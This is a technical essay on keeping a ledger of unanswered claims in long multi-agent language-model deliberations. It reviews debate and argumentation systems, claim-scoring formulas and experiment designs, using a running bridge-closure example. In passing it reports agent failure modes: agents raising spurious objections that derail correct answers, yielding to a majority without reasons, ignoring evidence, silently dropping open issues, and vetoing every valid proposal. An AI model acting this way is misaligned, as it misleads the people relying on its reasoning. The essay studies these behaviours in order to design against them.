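TreeDebater did better on both measures, but the full debates covered only four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek, and each debate had three participants. In the DeepSeek debates, participants rated TreeDebater's rebuttals and closing speeches slightly lower than Agent4Debate's.

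It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the debate flow tree. TreeDebater also had rehearsal trees, feedback from a simulated audience and a tool for keeping speeches within the time limit. Agent4Debate regularly exceeded the limit, especially in closing speeches, and the experimenters cut off whatever didn't fit.

Wang and colleagues did test TreeDebater without the flow trees, but report only how this changed its choice of actions in rebuttals. With the trees, it attacked, rebutted and returned to its earlier claims, much like human experts. Without them, its actions were less varied. Agent4Debate mostly responded to the latest speech. This suggests that the trees help a model return to older points, such as the ambulance claim. But more varied actions aren't necessarily better, and the test doesn't show whether the speeches were less convincing without the trees.

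Returning to many points can also put listeners off. One participant who preferred Agent4Debate's rebuttal complained that TreeDebater was picking apart "every detail of the other side's argument". An agent given a long list of unanswered claims could easily do the same.

A ledger for a deliberation needs more than two states for each claim. TreeDebater marks a claim as attacked whether the attack is strong or trivial, and it has no state for a conceded claim because debaters rarely concede anything. A tree also lets each reply answer only one claim. If the structural engineer explains that repairs would take only one weekend, that answers both the ambulance claim and the rush-hour claim, so the ledger has to let one reply link to several claims.

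### Elenchus and tensions between claims

Two claims can conflict even though neither is a reply to the other. The budget officer might write in round 3 that the cracks can be repaired while the bridge stays open to traffic, and in round 12 that the repair crew needs the full width of the bridge. A ledger that only links replies would list both claims without showing that they conflict.

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system that looks for such conflicts. A human expert states commitments and denials about a topic, and a language model questions them and records a tension when some of them seem incompatible. The expert can resolve the tension by retracting or refining a statement, and the system then also records that the original combination was incoherent. If the expert instead denies that there is a conflict, the tension comes off the open list.

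Elenchus is partly modelled on the medieval exercise that Hamblin described. It keeps its records on GitHub, a website for software projects, where each commitment, denial, tension and challenge has its own numbered page with a label, comments and a history. The model loads the current state from these pages at the start of each session, so it doesn't depend on a summary of earlier sessions. The expert can read and correct everything the model has recorded. The same arrangement could let a person inspect a deliberation's ledger while the agents are still talking.

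Allen tried Elenchus in one session with one expert. The session started from a 350-word section of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from. The model turned this section into ten initial commitments and then raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments and no open tensions. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that researchers had already documented from the standard's development, which involved 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences.

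This shows that a model can ask sensible questions and keep orderly records. But the expert had helped edit the PROV specifications and already knew the problems. Allen calls the case study illustrative and didn't compare Elenchus with another method. Elenchus also has no safeguard against tensions the model fails to notice.

In Elenchus, the person who made the statements decides whether a tension between them is real. That is reasonable for an expert who is responsible for the result. But in a deliberation among models, the budget officer shouldn't be able to clear a tension between its own claims just by contesting it. The ledger should keep the tension open, with the budget officer's explanation, until someone else has reviewed it.

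### TumorBoard's graph of claims and evidence

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed ledger for decisions about patients with brain tumors. Agents for radiology, pathology, molecular diagnosis, guidelines and treatment planning must fill in set fields in each message, including an identifier, the claim, its evidence, the period for which it holds, the agent's confidence, prerequisites and conflicts with other claims. A critic agent looks for problems such as missing evidence or outdated recommendations. The specialist it challenges must provide new evidence, narrow the claim, lower its confidence or refer the case to a person.

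The ledger connects these messages with four types of links, and each would be useful for the bridge:

| Link | Meaning | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Evidence backs a claim | The ambulance service's estimate backs A |
| Conflict | Two claims can't both be true | The repair crew needs the full width, but B1 assumes traffic can continue |
| Supersession | A newer finding replaces an older one | A second load test replaces the first, which stays in the ledger |
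| Dependency | A recommendation requires a finding | Closing the bridge requires room on the ring road |

The dependency link would expose the problem with C2 even if no agent has objected. If the recommendation is to close the bridge in March but it depends on a lane that opens in May, a prerequisite will be missing when the bridge closes.

TumorBoard also rejects circular support. If the traffic planner cites the structural engineer for the ring road's capacity, and the engineer's only source is the traffic planner, neither statement counts as evidence for the other. This rule is worth copying because two agents that cite each other can look like independent sources.

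A recommendation gets the lowest confidence among the claims it requires. If those claims have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the recommendation gets 0.6. If these figures were accurate probabilities and the claims were independent, the probability that all three are true would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43. So the rule prevents a recommendation from looking more certain than its least certain claim, but it can still overstate the recommendation's certainty.

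Unlike Elenchus, TumorBoard was compared with a version without the ledger. Liu and colleagues used 360 cases, some from public data and some written by experts, and scored the recommended actions against expert answers.

| Measure | With ledger | Without ledger |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for recommended actions | 0.772 | 0.733 |
| Recommendations linked to evidence | 92.7% | 84.1% |
| Agreement without supporting evidence | 2.5% | 7.9% |
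| Harmful recommendations | 3.9% | 7.3% |

All four differences favor the ledger, and both versions generated about 14,000 tokens per case, so extra text doesn't explain them. However, Liu and colleagues don't name the model they used, and two of their results conflict. They tested TumorBoard twice without its final safety check, under different names, and report an F1 score of 0.741 in one table and 0.776 in another. That gap of 0.035 is almost as large as the ledger's apparent effect of 0.039, so the comparison is weak evidence that the ledger improved the recommendations.

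The agents also worked from a prepared packet of evidence for each case. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the ledger kept an early objection in view after many rounds of argument, or whether it made another agent answer that objection.

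## Choosing which unanswered claims to show again and when to close them

The bridge ledger grows by about ten entries a round, so by round 100 it would contain 1,000. If 32% of them are unanswered, as in the audit example, listing those 320 would take about 9,600 tokens. Showing the list to five agents would cost only about 50 cents a round at $10 per million tokens. The bigger problem is that an agent shown 320 open points will probably overlook most of them.

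The software therefore needs a rule for choosing a few entries for the next prompt. It also needs a rule for closing entries, or it will keep showing the same ones.

### Scoring the strength of a claim

One way to choose is by strength. Quantitative argumentation gives each claim a starting score between 0 and 1, then adjusts that score based on which other claims attack or support the claim. A common method is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. The formulas below follow *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026).

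Let $\tau(a)$ be the starting score of claim $a$ and $\sigma(a)$ its final score. The first step combines the final scores of all its attackers into one force, and those of all its supporters into another:

$$v_a^-=1-\prod_{b\in\text{Att}(a)}(1-\sigma(b)),\qquad v_a^+=1-\prod_{b\in\text{Sup}(a)}(1-\sigma(b)).$$

Two attackers with scores of 0.5 have a combined force of 0.75, and a claim without attackers has an attacking force of 0. The second step subtracts the attacking force from the supporting force, which gives the balance $d_a=v_a^+-v_a^-$, and moves the starting score up or down accordingly:

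$$\sigma(a)=\begin{cases}\tau(a)+d_a\,(1-\tau(a)) & \text{if } d_a\ge 0,\\ \tau(a)+d_a\,\tau(a) & \text{if } d_a<0.\end{cases}$$

None of the six entries in the bridge ledger has supporters, so each final score is the starting score multiplied by one minus the attacking force. The calculation starts with the entries that have no attackers.

| Entry | Starting score | Attacked by | Calculation | Final score |
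|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer ambulance trips | 0.7 | – | – | 0.70 |
| B: cracks | 0.8 | B1 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.40 |
| B1: repairable under traffic | 0.5 | – | – | 0.50 |
| C: ring road | 0.6 | C1 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) | 0.48 |
| C1: full at rush hour | 0.5 | C2 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) | 0.20 |
| C2: new lane in May | 0.6 | – | – | 0.60 |

C shows why the order of calculation matters. Before anyone mentioned the new lane, C1 had a score of 0.5 and lowered C's score to 0.30. C2 then weakened C1, so C's score rose to 0.48.

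The unanswered entries are A, B1 and C2. If the budget allows two of them, the software shows A (0.70) and C2 (0.60) and leaves B1 (0.50) for later.

The formula doesn't affect this choice, though, because an unanswered claim without supporters keeps its starting score. The ranking therefore depends entirely on who set those scores, and two raters could easily differ by the 0.1 that separates C2 from B1. DF-QuAD is more useful for claims that have had replies. B, for example, lost half its score to a reply that nobody has checked.

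Scores for answered claims also depend on the formula. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) gives both DF-QuAD and an alternative called QEM, in which weak attacks lower a claim's score less. QEM would give B a score of 0.64 and C a score of 0.53, which reverses their order. Under DF-QuAD, many weak attacks add up. Ten objections with a score of 0.2 each would remove 89% of a claim's score. If all ten are versions of the same objection, that reduction is far too large, so duplicates have to be merged before scoring. *ARGORA* (2026), which applies such scores to decisions by language models, also lists a version that counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter.

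*Rashomon Memory* (2026) uses an older method that needs no starting scores. It accepts every unattacked claim, then every claim whose attackers are each attacked by an accepted claim, and so on. For the bridge, it accepts A, B1, C2 and C, and rejects B and C1. But it accepts the ambulance claim only because nobody has attacked it, which is a poor reason to believe it. DF-QuAD has a milder form of the same problem, because a claim that everyone overlooked keeps its full score.

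### Relevance, age and the token budget

A strong claim may have little bearing on the decision. To test this, suppose the ledger also contains the proposal to close the bridge, with a starting score of 0.5. B and C support it, and A attacks it. DF-QuAD gives the proposal a final score of 0.49. Removing one unanswered entry at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Entry removed | Score of the proposal | Change |
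|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | +0.35 |
| B1 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| C2 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

A also ranks first by this measure, but B1 moves above C2 because B1 weakens the strongest argument for closing the bridge. B1 is therefore the obvious entry to add once there is room for three.

Neither measure accounts for how long an entry has waited. If the software always shows the highest-scoring entries, the engineer's caveat that the load test took place only in dry weather might never appear. Reserving perhaps one place in five for the entry that has gone longest without a reply would prevent this. If the agents have seen an entry two or three times and still haven't replied, the software should ask a particular agent or a person to respond to it.

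A badly ordered list can hide the entries that matter most. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, gave three debating agents a shared memory and planted false facts that contradicted true ones. For each question, the software considered at most 40 stored facts, ordered by a trust score and by how closely they were linked to names in the question, but not by relevance. Only 12 of the 51 planted contradictions made it past this limit. When the limit was 200 facts, 40 did, and the prompts hardly grew because they had a separate token budget. A ledger can have the same problem, so anyone running one should log which entries never reach a prompt.

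With the higher limit, Khan and colleagues compared showing agents both sides of a contradiction with showing them only the side that the software ranked higher. Showing both raised the average match between the agents' answers and the correct ones from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The false fact prevailed on 7 of 122 questions instead of 22. This suggests showing a disputed claim with the strongest reply to it. However, all the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, and the false facts came from templates. Giving agents the whole conversation was still the most accurate, but it used about 13 times as many tokens.

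Khan and colleagues also tried to reject doubtful facts before storing them, partly by checking how well each one connected to what was already in the memory. This stopped only 3 of the 122 false facts. All the false facts used names already in the memory, while only 53% of the correct answers did. A claim's starting score therefore shouldn't depend on how well it fits what the group already believes, because an unfamiliar but correct objection would score badly.

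The prompt should also explain what it means for an entry to be on the list. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) has a model choose a threshold for admitting objections and give its reason. The instructions describe an admitted objection as "a response target", not as evidence that it is right. The model must also record every objection it rejects, so a person can check whether the threshold was too strict.

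### Letting a model rank the arguments

A simpler option is to give a model the discussion and ask it to rank the arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such rankings match scores calculated with QuAD, an earlier relative of DF-QuAD. The two formulas are identical for claims that have only attackers, so QuAD would give the six bridge entries the same scores as DF-QuAD.

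Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, received the text of arguments from 19 online debates and from the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, but no information about which arguments attacked or supported which. The table shows the average rank correlation with QuAD, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Debate | Arguments | Simple prompt | Prompt with three worked examples |
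|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Online debates | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, but the match was still only moderate and was worse in the longer debates. The largest debate had 39 arguments, while the bridge ledger had 230 entries by round 23.

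The order of the arguments mattered too. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing which ones attacked or supported each other, then tested Llama 3 70B again with the worked examples. Its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model evidently relied partly on the flow of the conversation.

Within the online debates, the correlation also varied with argument length. With the simple prompt, it was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest. Worked examples almost removed this difference, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. They reduced the effect of position less, and the models did worst on the earliest quarter of arguments, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 for the other quarters.

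These results don't show that the models are bad at recognizing good arguments. Every argument started with a score of 0.5, so the QuAD ranking reflected only the pattern of attacks and support, and a model could lose points for correctly noticing a weak argument. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

The models were better at finding the links. With worked examples, they had an F1 score of 0.71 on the online debates. A link counted as correct only if both arguments and its type were right. So it makes sense to have a model propose the links and starting scores, a person check the important ones, and an ordinary program do the arithmetic.

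### Who sees the open entries

If all agents see the chosen entries, any agent who knows an answer can reply. The traffic planner might know of an ambulance station on the far bank that the emergency planner forgot. But if five agents write at once, they may all answer the same entry, or each may leave it to the others.

A list of open objections may also encourage agents to find fault. In a legal example from *L-MAD*, all three agents answered correctly in round 1, but in round 2 one of them raised a spurious objection and the whole group switched to the wrong answer. The agents had been told to criticize earlier answers, which encouraged needless doubts. The prompt should therefore let an agent reply that a claim is correct or doesn't affect the decision.

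Showing an entry only to the agent that owes a reply makes it clear who is responsible. C2 answers the point about rush hour made by the residents' representative, so the representative owes the reply. Nobody obviously owes a reply to A, because the emergency planner didn't address it to anyone. The software or a moderator would have to assign the reply, perhaps to the traffic planner, and a wrong assignment could produce a confident reply from an agent that knows nothing about ambulances.

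Purely private lists of open issues are risky because an agent can drop an issue when it rewrites its list, without anyone noticing. In the negotiation simulations of *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), each agent keeps a ledger with a field for open issues, which the other agents never see, and rewrites that field every turn in at most five sentences.

If only the judge sees the entries, the entries can't distract the agents or start new arguments. *Minority Sentinel* does something similar after a debate. An outside model reads the majority's and minority's reasoning, then reports whether the minority has new evidence or has found an error. This can stop a vote from overriding a good objection. But the agents can't reply once the debate is over, so the judge of the bridge discussion would know that the ambulance claim is unanswered but not whether it has a good answer.

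It seems best to give one agent the full entry and require a reply, show the others a one-line version, and give the judge the complete list at the end. Requiring a reply addresses a common problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found 456 discussions in which agents failed to engage properly with each other's reasoning. In 156 of these, they ignored evidence or reasoning or didn't challenge it enough, and in only five they refused to revise a position.

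### BoardroomAI's rules for objections

*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a system with explicit rules for what can happen to an objection. Specialist agents discuss a decision, and a person can step in at any time to change the budget, withdraw evidence or challenge an assumption. The software then identifies which earlier conclusions need to be reconsidered.

It stores the discussion as a decision graph. The nodes include evidence, assumptions, constraints, claims, objections, alternatives, risks and decisions, each with an owner, a status, a source and a time. Links record, for example, that one node requires, supports, rebuts or replaces another. A separate "undercuts" link marks an attack on the reasoning behind a conclusion rather than on the conclusion itself.

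A claim can have several independent justifications. If it loses some of them, the software marks it as weakened. If it loses all of them, it becomes stale and needs repair. In Manivannan's example, a company plans a staged product launch with a budget of 100 million, and the person in charge then cuts the budget to 40 million. The smaller budget rules out paid advertising, but the case for regional partnerships still holds because it has its own justification.

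A rebuttal makes a claim contested but doesn't delete it. Only an explicit rule or authoritative evidence can invalidate the claim's justification. So the engineer's point about the cracks stays in the graph even if four bridge agents agree that the cracks can be repaired under traffic, though an inspection report could invalidate it. The software also gives agents' votes no direct weight when it ranks the alternatives.

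Every objection has one of five dispositions. Manivannan names them without defining each one, but for the ambulance claim they could work like this:

| Disposition | Example |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has dealt with the longer trips. |
| Answered | The city will station an ambulance on the far bank. |
| Accepted-residual | Trips will take six minutes longer, and the group recommends closing the bridge anyway. |
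| Rejected-with-basis | Dispatch records show that ambulances don't use this bridge. |
| Deferred-by-human | The city council will decide later what delay is acceptable. |

The ledger should record a claim's disposition, such as open or closed, in a separate field from its reply status. It marks a claim as answered even if the reply is bad, but BoardroomAI allows an objection to be closed only on a valid basis. An entry could therefore have a reply and still be open.

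The discussion can stop when all of these conditions hold:

- The reasons for the decision contain nothing stale.
- The group has resolved all hard constraints, such as a maximum budget.
- Every objection is answered, accepted as residual or explicitly deferred.
- The evidence and the budget meet thresholds set in advance.
- No question that requires a human is open.

The third condition leaves out objections that the group rejected with a basis. This is presumably an oversight, because one such objection would keep the discussion open forever if the condition is applied as written.

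If the conditions don't hold, the system abstains or reports that the decision is unresolved. Its output includes a minority report, which lists each objection that is open or accepted as residual, with the evidence and the condition under which it would change the recommendation. For the bridge, the system might report that the ambulance service estimates a six-minute delay, and that the group should reconsider if the service confirms this figure and can't station a crew on the far bank.

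### Correct updates and missing context

Manivannan first tested how the software updates the graph, using 600 generated graphs with 64 to 512 nodes and no language model. After a change to one or two nodes, the software found exactly the same conclusions as a full recalculation while inspecting only 14.6% of the nodes on average. But these graphs contained every link. When Manivannan deleted 10% of the links at random, the software found exactly the same conclusions in only 60% of cases. Models that build a ledger from real discussions will miss some links, so 60% is probably the more realistic figure.

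A second test used language-model agents on 12 invented business decisions. Each case had four options, supporting evidence, hard constraints and weighted criteria, and a later change altered which option was best. Selective repair reactivated only the specialists whose work the change affected. This preserved everything that didn't need to change, but the system reached a valid decision in only six of the 12 cases and abstained in the other six. Three comparison setups, including a single agent and a complete new discussion, reached valid decisions every time.

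When the system abstained, the agent writing the decision had received the affected parts of the graph and some hand-picked premises, but not the complete constraints and criteria. It therefore couldn't establish that an option was allowed or that it was the best one. Abstaining was better than guessing, but it made the selective method much less useful.

Manivannan proposes always adding the relevant hard constraints, the criteria with their weights, the basis of each surviving option, unresolved objections and major risks, and the source passages needed to check the claims. This remedy is untested. The experiments also didn't test whether the dispositions or minority reports improve decisions.

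The same problem could easily affect a ledger. "A new lane opens in May" means little to an agent that doesn't also see C, C1 and the planned start of the closure. Showing C2 with the two claims above it takes about 90 tokens instead of 30, and the city's constraints and criteria also need space. A few entries with enough context are probably more useful than a long list without it.

### Who may close an entry

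Each possible decision-maker invites a different error:

| Who closes the entry | Likely error | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Its author | Refuses a good answer, or gives in to the majority | Require a specific reason either way |
| The opponent | Treats its own weak reply as sufficient | Require someone else to confirm |
| A moderator | Applies its own standards to everything | Allow "unresolved" and state the standards |
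| A person | Approves a long list without reading it | Send only the critical entries |

A claim's author knows best what the claim meant, but giving authors the final say can block a decision. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports a test in which six agents evaluated six technical proposals that all met the basic requirements. When any agent could veto a proposal, the group accepted none. When only the average score counted, it accepted all six, because high scores from some agents outweighed the objections of others.

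They also tried a rule between these extremes. An objection counted only if it named a concrete, checkable flaw, and it stayed open until the objector withdrew it or acknowledged a rebuttal. The group accepted two proposals under this rule, and three with other settings adjusted. They ran each rule only once, and the objection rule came with additional filters, so these numbers are only illustrative. The numbers also don't show which proposals deserved acceptance. But requiring a concrete flaw seems a sensible way to let authors resist without giving them an unlimited veto.

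The agent that made a claim can also withdraw it too easily. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, agents often adopted another answer without seeing any reason for it. If the emergency planner withdraws the ambulance claim because the other four want to move on, the ledger should record that no argument led to the withdrawal.

The opponent has the opposite incentive. If the traffic planner can close the rush-hour objection by mentioning a lane that opens in May, nobody has to address what happens in March. An opponent should be able to propose closing an entry but not close it alone.

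A moderator can prevent both problems by being the only one allowed to change the ledger. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) has this rule for its list of research tasks, which only the central coordinating agent can edit. But the moderator's values can then determine the result. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, use a separate model as an adjudicator. It scores each challenge and each rebuttal for logic and for ethics, and combines the two scores using fixed weights. If $s_c$ is the challenge's combined score, $s_r$ the rebuttal's and $m$ a required margin, the verdict is

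$$\begin{cases}\text{challenge valid} & \text{if } s_c-s_r\ge m,\\ \text{rebuttal valid} & \text{if } s_r-s_c\ge m,\\ \text{unresolved} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the ambulance objection scores 0.5 for logic and 0.9 for ethics, a reply about cost scores 0.8 and 0.4, and the margin needed to win is 0.2. The reply wins if only logic counts, and the objection wins if only ethics counts. With equal weights, the objection scores 0.7 and the reply 0.6, so the gap is smaller than the margin and the dispute stays unresolved.

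Giovannelli and Kent observed such a reversal in debates about free will between an agent that relied on empirical evidence and one that accepted supernatural explanations. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator judged by logic alone or by logic and ethics, and the other agent did better when only ethics counted. Each setting had ten debates, all run with OpenAI's o4-mini. The question of free will has no agreed answer, so the test can't show which adjudicator was right, but it does show that anyone who uses the result should be able to see the moderator's standards. When a dispute is unresolved, the defending agent must also add the uncertainty to its stored position, so the point isn't lost.

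A person should decide questions of value, such as how much ambulance delay is acceptable. In BoardroomAI, only a human can defer a mandatory value judgment. But reviewing the roughly 74 unanswered entries in round 23 would take about two and a half hours at two minutes each, and few people would read the last ones carefully.

In the bridge discussion, the moderator could propose a status for the entry and quote the reply that supports it. The entry's author could then accept that status or say what the reply fails to address. A person would settle the status only if the moderator and author still disagreed and the entry could change the decision about the bridge.

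### When to end the discussion

Agreement among the agents is a common reason to stop. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a debate between two agents ends when they agree. If they keep swapping answers, the software passes the question to another stage, because further rounds would be pointless. Such a rule saves tokens, but the bridge agents could all agree in round 3 before anyone has dealt with the ambulance claim. Agreement should therefore end a deliberation only if no critical entry is open.

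The discussion also needs a limit on rounds, since some disagreements won't go away. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes DCI, a system that always ends with a decision. If the agents haven't converged by the last round, it picks an option using a fixed series of rules. The final report includes the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision. DCI also doesn't accept new proposals in the last round. A similar rule for claims would give the bridge agents one round only for replies. Urgent new evidence should still go into the report, with a note that nobody had time to answer it.

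Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DCI had to force a decision in 51% of sessions and produced a minority report in 98% of cases, while the other methods produced none. That comparison is not very informative, because DCI's format requires a minority report. The single agent listed more objections per task than DCI (7.3 compared with 3.8) and more risks (10.5 compared with 4.3). Readers may also stop paying attention to minority reports if nearly every decision comes with one. A minority report should contain only objections that could change the decision, in their original wording.

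DCI also used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent, and a judge model rated its results slightly lower overall (8.24 compared with 8.84 out of 10). It did better than the single agent only on five tasks that required combining information held by different agents (9.56 compared with 9.25). On routine tasks it scored 5.39, compared with 7.88 for the single agent. Such a procedure makes more sense for decisions with serious consequences than for minor ones.

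Closed entries sometimes need reopening. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) suggest tracking each claim's score and checking how often it crosses a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the ring-road claim C crosses twice: it starts at 0.60, drops to 0.30 when C1 arrives, and rises to 0.48 after C2. A claim that has crossed twice in three rounds is a poor candidate for closing, even if its current score looks good.

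The software doesn't have to recalculate every score each round, because a new claim that neither attacks nor supports any older claim leaves the older scores unchanged. It needs to recheck a closed entry only when a reply arrives anywhere below it or a fact behind its disposition changes. For example, if the opening of the new lane is delayed from May to September, C2 is no longer true, so the software should reopen the rush-hour objection and alert whoever approved the closure.

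## Testing whether a ledger helps

A ledger adds overhead and can mislead the agents, so anyone planning to rely on one should test it first. A limited search found no direct test of a ledger of unanswered claims in long debates. Wan and colleagues suggested shared evidence ledgers but didn't test one. Some systems keep open points in view. *D2MDT* (2026), which simulates medical consultations, passes only the unresolved part of the discussion to the next round, and Giovannelli and Kent make agents review every unresolved dispute when they next revise their position. But the most useful comparisons between agents with and without a shared record come from travel planning and question answering.

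### A shared notebook for travel planning

In *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025) had a group of GPT-4o agents plan trips of three to seven days. Agents specializing in transportation, hotels, restaurants and attractions searched a database, and another agent wrote the plan. The planner read only the conversation in one version, and in the other it also read a notebook of all the specialists' search results.

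| Measure | Conversation only | With notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that met every requirement | 1.25% | 5.00% |
| Plans that met all the user's own requirements | 5.00% | 13.75% |
| User requirements met, counted one by one | 12.90% | 39.78% |

The percentages suggest that there were 80 tasks, so the first row probably compares one plan with four, a difference that could be due to chance. The last row is better evidence that the notebook helped. The notebook also reduced the number of invented places and flights. Without it, 17.5% of the plans contained at least one.

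However, the notebook included search results that no specialist had mentioned in the conversation, so the study can't separate the benefit of keeping old information in view from that of adding new information. The planner with the notebook also had more text to work with.

### Omni-Decision's evidence ledger

*Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions using video, audio, images and web pages. The system first lists the evidence a question requires. It then keeps a ledger of which of that evidence is still missing, which facts and calculations are complete, what evidence supports them, and which findings conflict.

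After each search, a critic model decides what the result establishes, and a program updates the ledger. A planner model chooses the next step. It reads the ledger and the newest result, but not the older ones. If $U^b$ is the set of essential needs that are still open, $F$ the required facts and $C$ the unresolved conflicts, the system is ready to answer when

$$U^b=\varnothing,\qquad F\ \text{is complete},\qquad C=\varnothing.$$

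Ma and colleagues compared this with two other ways of giving the planner its earlier results. The table shows accuracy on 360 questions.

| What the planner reads | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 91.0% | 78.8% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Rolling summary | 77.0% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| Raw history | 74.6% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 60.3% |

The comparison with the summary is a good one because the summary could be no longer than the ledger at the same step, and both versions kept the critic and the stopping rules. The planner got 293 questions right with the ledger and 246 with the summary. The raw-history version also lacked the check on its final answer, so the missing ledger may explain only part of its lower score.

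Ma and colleagues suggest that a ledger helps more in longer tasks because there is more to keep track of. The ledger's lead over the raw history fits this, at 16 points on easy questions and 23 to 24 on the others. But its lead over the summary was smallest on hard questions, at 6 points, so the results give no clear sign that this lead would keep growing in a long deliberation.

A debate is also harder to track than a question. Omni-Decision can list most of what it needs at the start, whereas a debate produces new claims in every round, and agents may disagree about whether a reply is good enough.

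*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) tested stored arguments in two-agent debates. Its software extracts arguments from each turn, scores them and uses a formula to calculate the position the agent must express. Agents that kept arguments from all earlier turns ended 0.165 closer together, on a scale from 0 to 2, than agents that kept only those from the latest turn. But ending closer together isn't necessarily better, and since the formula set the agents' positions, the result is weak evidence about agents that merely read a list.

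### A fair experiment

A direct test needs questions with known answers, such as invented decisions in which the stated criteria make one option best. Some should be questions that a single model gets wrong, so that the discussion has a chance to do better. The same agents then discuss each question under four conditions. For a discussion as long as the one about the bridge, the conditions could look like this after the first compaction:

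| Condition | What the agents see of rounds 1–18 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Every turn, word for word | 72,000 |
| Rolling summary | One summary | 6,000 |
| Summary with ledger | A shorter summary (4,000) and open claims (2,000) | 6,000 |
| Summary with excerpts | The same shorter summary and random passages from those rounds (2,000) | 6,000 |

The full record can't have the same budget as the other conditions, so it serves as a reference point. It also requires a model with a larger context window. Summarizers often write less than they are asked for, so the experimenter should log the actual lengths and, if the long summary is under its limit, trim the other two short conditions to match. Building the ledger takes extra model calls. To keep the total budget equal, the summarizer in the other two short conditions could use the same number of tokens to check its draft against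 the record.

In round 1, the experimenter plants three claims in the agents' turns:

| Type | Bridge example | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Ambulance trips will take six minutes longer | The agents weigh it and change the decision if it warrants that |
| Weak | The detour signs need new paint | An agent quickly explains why it doesn't matter |
| False | Trucks will have no route to the port | The agent with the road map refutes it |

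Each discussion should run once until just before the first compaction. Those in which nobody has replied to the planted claims should then continue from that point under all four conditions, so that differences between the conditions can't come from different beginnings. The strong claim should favor "yes" on half of the questions and "no" on the other half. Otherwise, a ledger that only makes agents more cautious could appear to make them more accurate. Every condition should also include the same request to answer open objections, because the request alone might produce more replies.

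Each comparison answers a different question:

- **Full record and rolling summary:** how much does compaction change the result?
- **Rolling summary and summary with excerpts:** is some of the original wording worth more than a longer summary?
- **Summary with excerpts and summary with ledger:** does it help to select and label the open claims, or is seeing any old text again enough?
- **Full record and summary with ledger:** were agents overlooking claims that they could still read?

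The third comparison matters most for deciding whether to build a ledger. The fourth is harder to interpret because the full record is also much longer. A fifth condition, the full record with a ledger, would give a clearer answer. Most of the constraint registry's benefit came from showing instructions separately, so a ledger might help even when nothing is missing.

The experiment should measure five things:

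- **Retention:** the share of planted claims that are still in the agents' input. The ledger has a built-in advantage here, so a high score is weak evidence that it helps.
- **Relevant replies:** the share of planted claims that receive one within ten rounds of the compaction.
- **Unexplained reversals:** their number, and their share of all reversals.
- **Decision accuracy:** the share of correct decisions, with abstentions counted separately, since Manivannan's system abstained in half of its test cases.
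- **Cost:** all tokens, including those used to build the ledger.

The people or models that score the transcripts shouldn't know which condition each one came from. Phrases such as "in reply to A" would reveal the condition, so the experimenter should remove them first.

A small pilot may be enough to show that a ledger produces more replies. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a test needs about 36 questions per condition to detect a rise in the reply rate from 20% to 50%, and about 350 to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. These figures assume separate questions for each condition, so using the same questions in every condition should reduce them somewhat. Running one discussion many times can't replace testing more questions.

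### How a ledger can go wrong

If the ledger doesn't help, the next step is to find out why. These are the main errors and how to spot them:

| Error | Bridge example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missed claim | The dry-weather caveat has no entry | A person who lists the claims in a few turns finds some that the ledger lacks |
| Distorted wording | "Would probably add six minutes" becomes "adds six minutes" | The entry lacks a condition, source or hedge found in the original |
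| False closure | A remark about ambulance costs closes the claim about longer trips | Someone who sees only the claim and the reply says that the reply doesn't answer it |
| Duplicates | Three entries say that ambulances will be slower | One reply closes an entry, but near-copies of it stay open |
| Crowding out | Remarks about signs and paint fill the list | Strong planted claims are in the ledger but rarely reach a prompt |
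| Shown but ignored | Every agent sees the ambulance claim for five rounds and nobody replies | Removing the entry doesn't change what the agents write |

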